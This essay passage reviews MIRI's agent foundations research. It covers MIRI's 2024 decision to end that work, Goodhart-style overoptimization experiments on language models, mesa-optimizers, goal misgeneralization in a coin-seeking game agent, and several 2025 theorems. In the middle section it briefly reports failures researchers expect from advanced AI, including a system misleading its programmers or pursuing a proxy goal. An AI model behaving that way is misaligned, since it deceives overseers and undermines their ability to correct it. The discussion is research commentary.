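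Soares replied with an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This seemingly small choice was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares thought AI developers could make similar mistakes early on if they lacked basic theory. He expected a better general understanding to help with many possible disasters, though he did not expect each theoretical problem to correspond to a particular one.

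The example shows that early design choices can matter for a long time. It is less clear that more theory would have helped, since storing the length was already a familiar alternative.

Dewey's percentages also don't account for timing, because they are conditional on the theory reaching maturity. If the theory had a 25 percent chance (an invented number) of maturing before anyone built advanced AI, his 10 percent would fall to 2.5 percent.

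### What MIRI gave up in 2024

MIRI changed its mind mainly about timing. In its end-of-year update for 2024, it wrote that alignment research had gone too slowly and that it had begun to scale back its own alignment research in late 2020. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI for a very long time.

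MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group. MIRI praised the team's work and did not call the theorems wrong or the problems unimportant. In the discussion, a MIRI employee added that leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still considered the work's existence a net good.

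The expected timelines were short. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median was nine years away. The average was 14.6 years, raised by one person's answer of 52.

One reader asked why MIRI, which wanted a long halt, would stop sponsoring research that the halt would give people time to finish. The employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more. But according to the strategy update, Soares shares Yudkowsky's view that people should enhance human intelligence before they attempt technical alignment. So Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected people without enhanced intelligence to be able to finish the theory, even with more time.

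In a footnote to the same update, one MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing that research remained MIRI's main strength in the longer run and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

### Concepts that researchers use on language models

MIRI's general ideas have lasted better than its theorems. In the 2017 discussion with Dewey, a reply on MIRI's behalf listed several failures that MIRI expected from advanced AI. A system might look for extreme solutions, optimize something that matched the intended goal only while the system was weak, or have reasons to mislead its programmers. None of these failures depends on the method used to build the system, and researchers now look for all of them in language models.

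The second failure is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart was an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975. Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, published a classification of its different forms in 2017. Then experiments made the idea quantitative. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI had a language model write many answers and picked the one that an automatic scorer liked best. A larger scoring model stood in for human judges. If d measures how far this selection moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, the judges' score followed roughly

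d × (α − β × d).

The score rises until d reaches α / (2β) and then falls, even though the automatic scorer's ratings keep increasing. A theorist could have predicted this shape, but a developer deciding when to stop optimizing needs α and β, which have to be measured.

Something similar happened with inner alignment, the problem of learned goals that differ from the training goal. The most influential account of it, from 2019, came partly from researchers connected with MIRI. It introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Its arguments are careful but informal, and it contains no theorems. It applies to machine learning in general but not to hand-written rules.

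In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple case in a video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The behavior did not require explicit search inside the network, so the experiment also showed that the problem was broader than mesa-optimizers.

In both cases, the idea came before the experiment, and the experiment made the idea useful to developers. The theorists deserve credit for taking these problems seriously early. But engineers also noticed some of them on their own, as Douglas Lenat did with Eurisko, and none of the experiments depended on AIXI or logical induction.

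### Theory in 2025 and 2026

Agent foundations research has continued outside MIRI. Some members of the old team became independent researchers, and Dovetail and Sequent are looking for general results. Some of the newer theorems rest on weaker assumptions about a system's internals.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Imagine that Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two distant regions of a gas. Each explains the gas with hidden variables, or "latents", which need not be the same. The theorem assumes that:

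1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two regions.
2. Each person's latent accounts for everything that connects the regions, so that once its value is known, one region carries no further information about the other.

Alice can then be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if she could work hers out from either region alone. Temperature meets this condition because she can measure it in either region.

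Anything that each region reveals on its own must be part of what connects them, so Bob's latent has to contain it. Conversely, Bob might use the complete state of either region as his latent, so if Alice's latent must always be recoverable from Bob's, each region must be enough to reveal it.

The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. You can nearly always tell from the second batch whether most of the first landed heads, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

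Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive into paradigms nobody knows yet. If this worked for alignment, it would provide what the argument for method-independent theory needs. For the theorem to apply to a trained network, the network must have a well-defined probabilistic model that matches people's model of two parts of the world, and something inside the network must account for the connection between those parts. The models may match closely enough about familiar things. They will not match where the AI predicts much better than people do, which is where people most need to understand it.

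The human concept also has to be a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell note that one does not always exist. Nobody has shown that consent or fairness is a natural latent, as temperature is. Even when every condition holds, the concept may be hard to find. Bob can use the raw state of one region as his latent, so a network that merely stored the position and speed of every molecule would satisfy the theorem. Someone would still have to know how to calculate the temperature from that data.

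Kosoy's programme drops the assumption that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world. Her "infra-Bayesian" agents work with sets of probability distributions and judge a plan by how it does under the worst distribution in the set. She has proved limits on how much such an agent loses in simple problems of repeated choice. These results concern algorithms that somebody would have to build, so they do not yet apply to transformers.

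The theorem closest to existing systems comes from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its architecture or training. The proof assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational. Competence here means that for every goal of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

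Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and watch what it does first. A repair robot that can either fix a machine or fetch an engineer reveals which it expects to work. With enough such choices, an observer can estimate P, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is one half, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.075. In experiments, the researchers also recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required competence.

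This supports one assumption of the older theorists, that capable agents would have models of the world. The theorem shows that, under its conditions, training has to produce such a model even if nobody designs it. But it covers only environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, where the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent working on the internet meets none of these conditions exactly. The theorem also does not apply to agents that care only about the result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a world model from such an agent's choices.

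The bound is also weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the same agent's error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent this competent could therefore have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.
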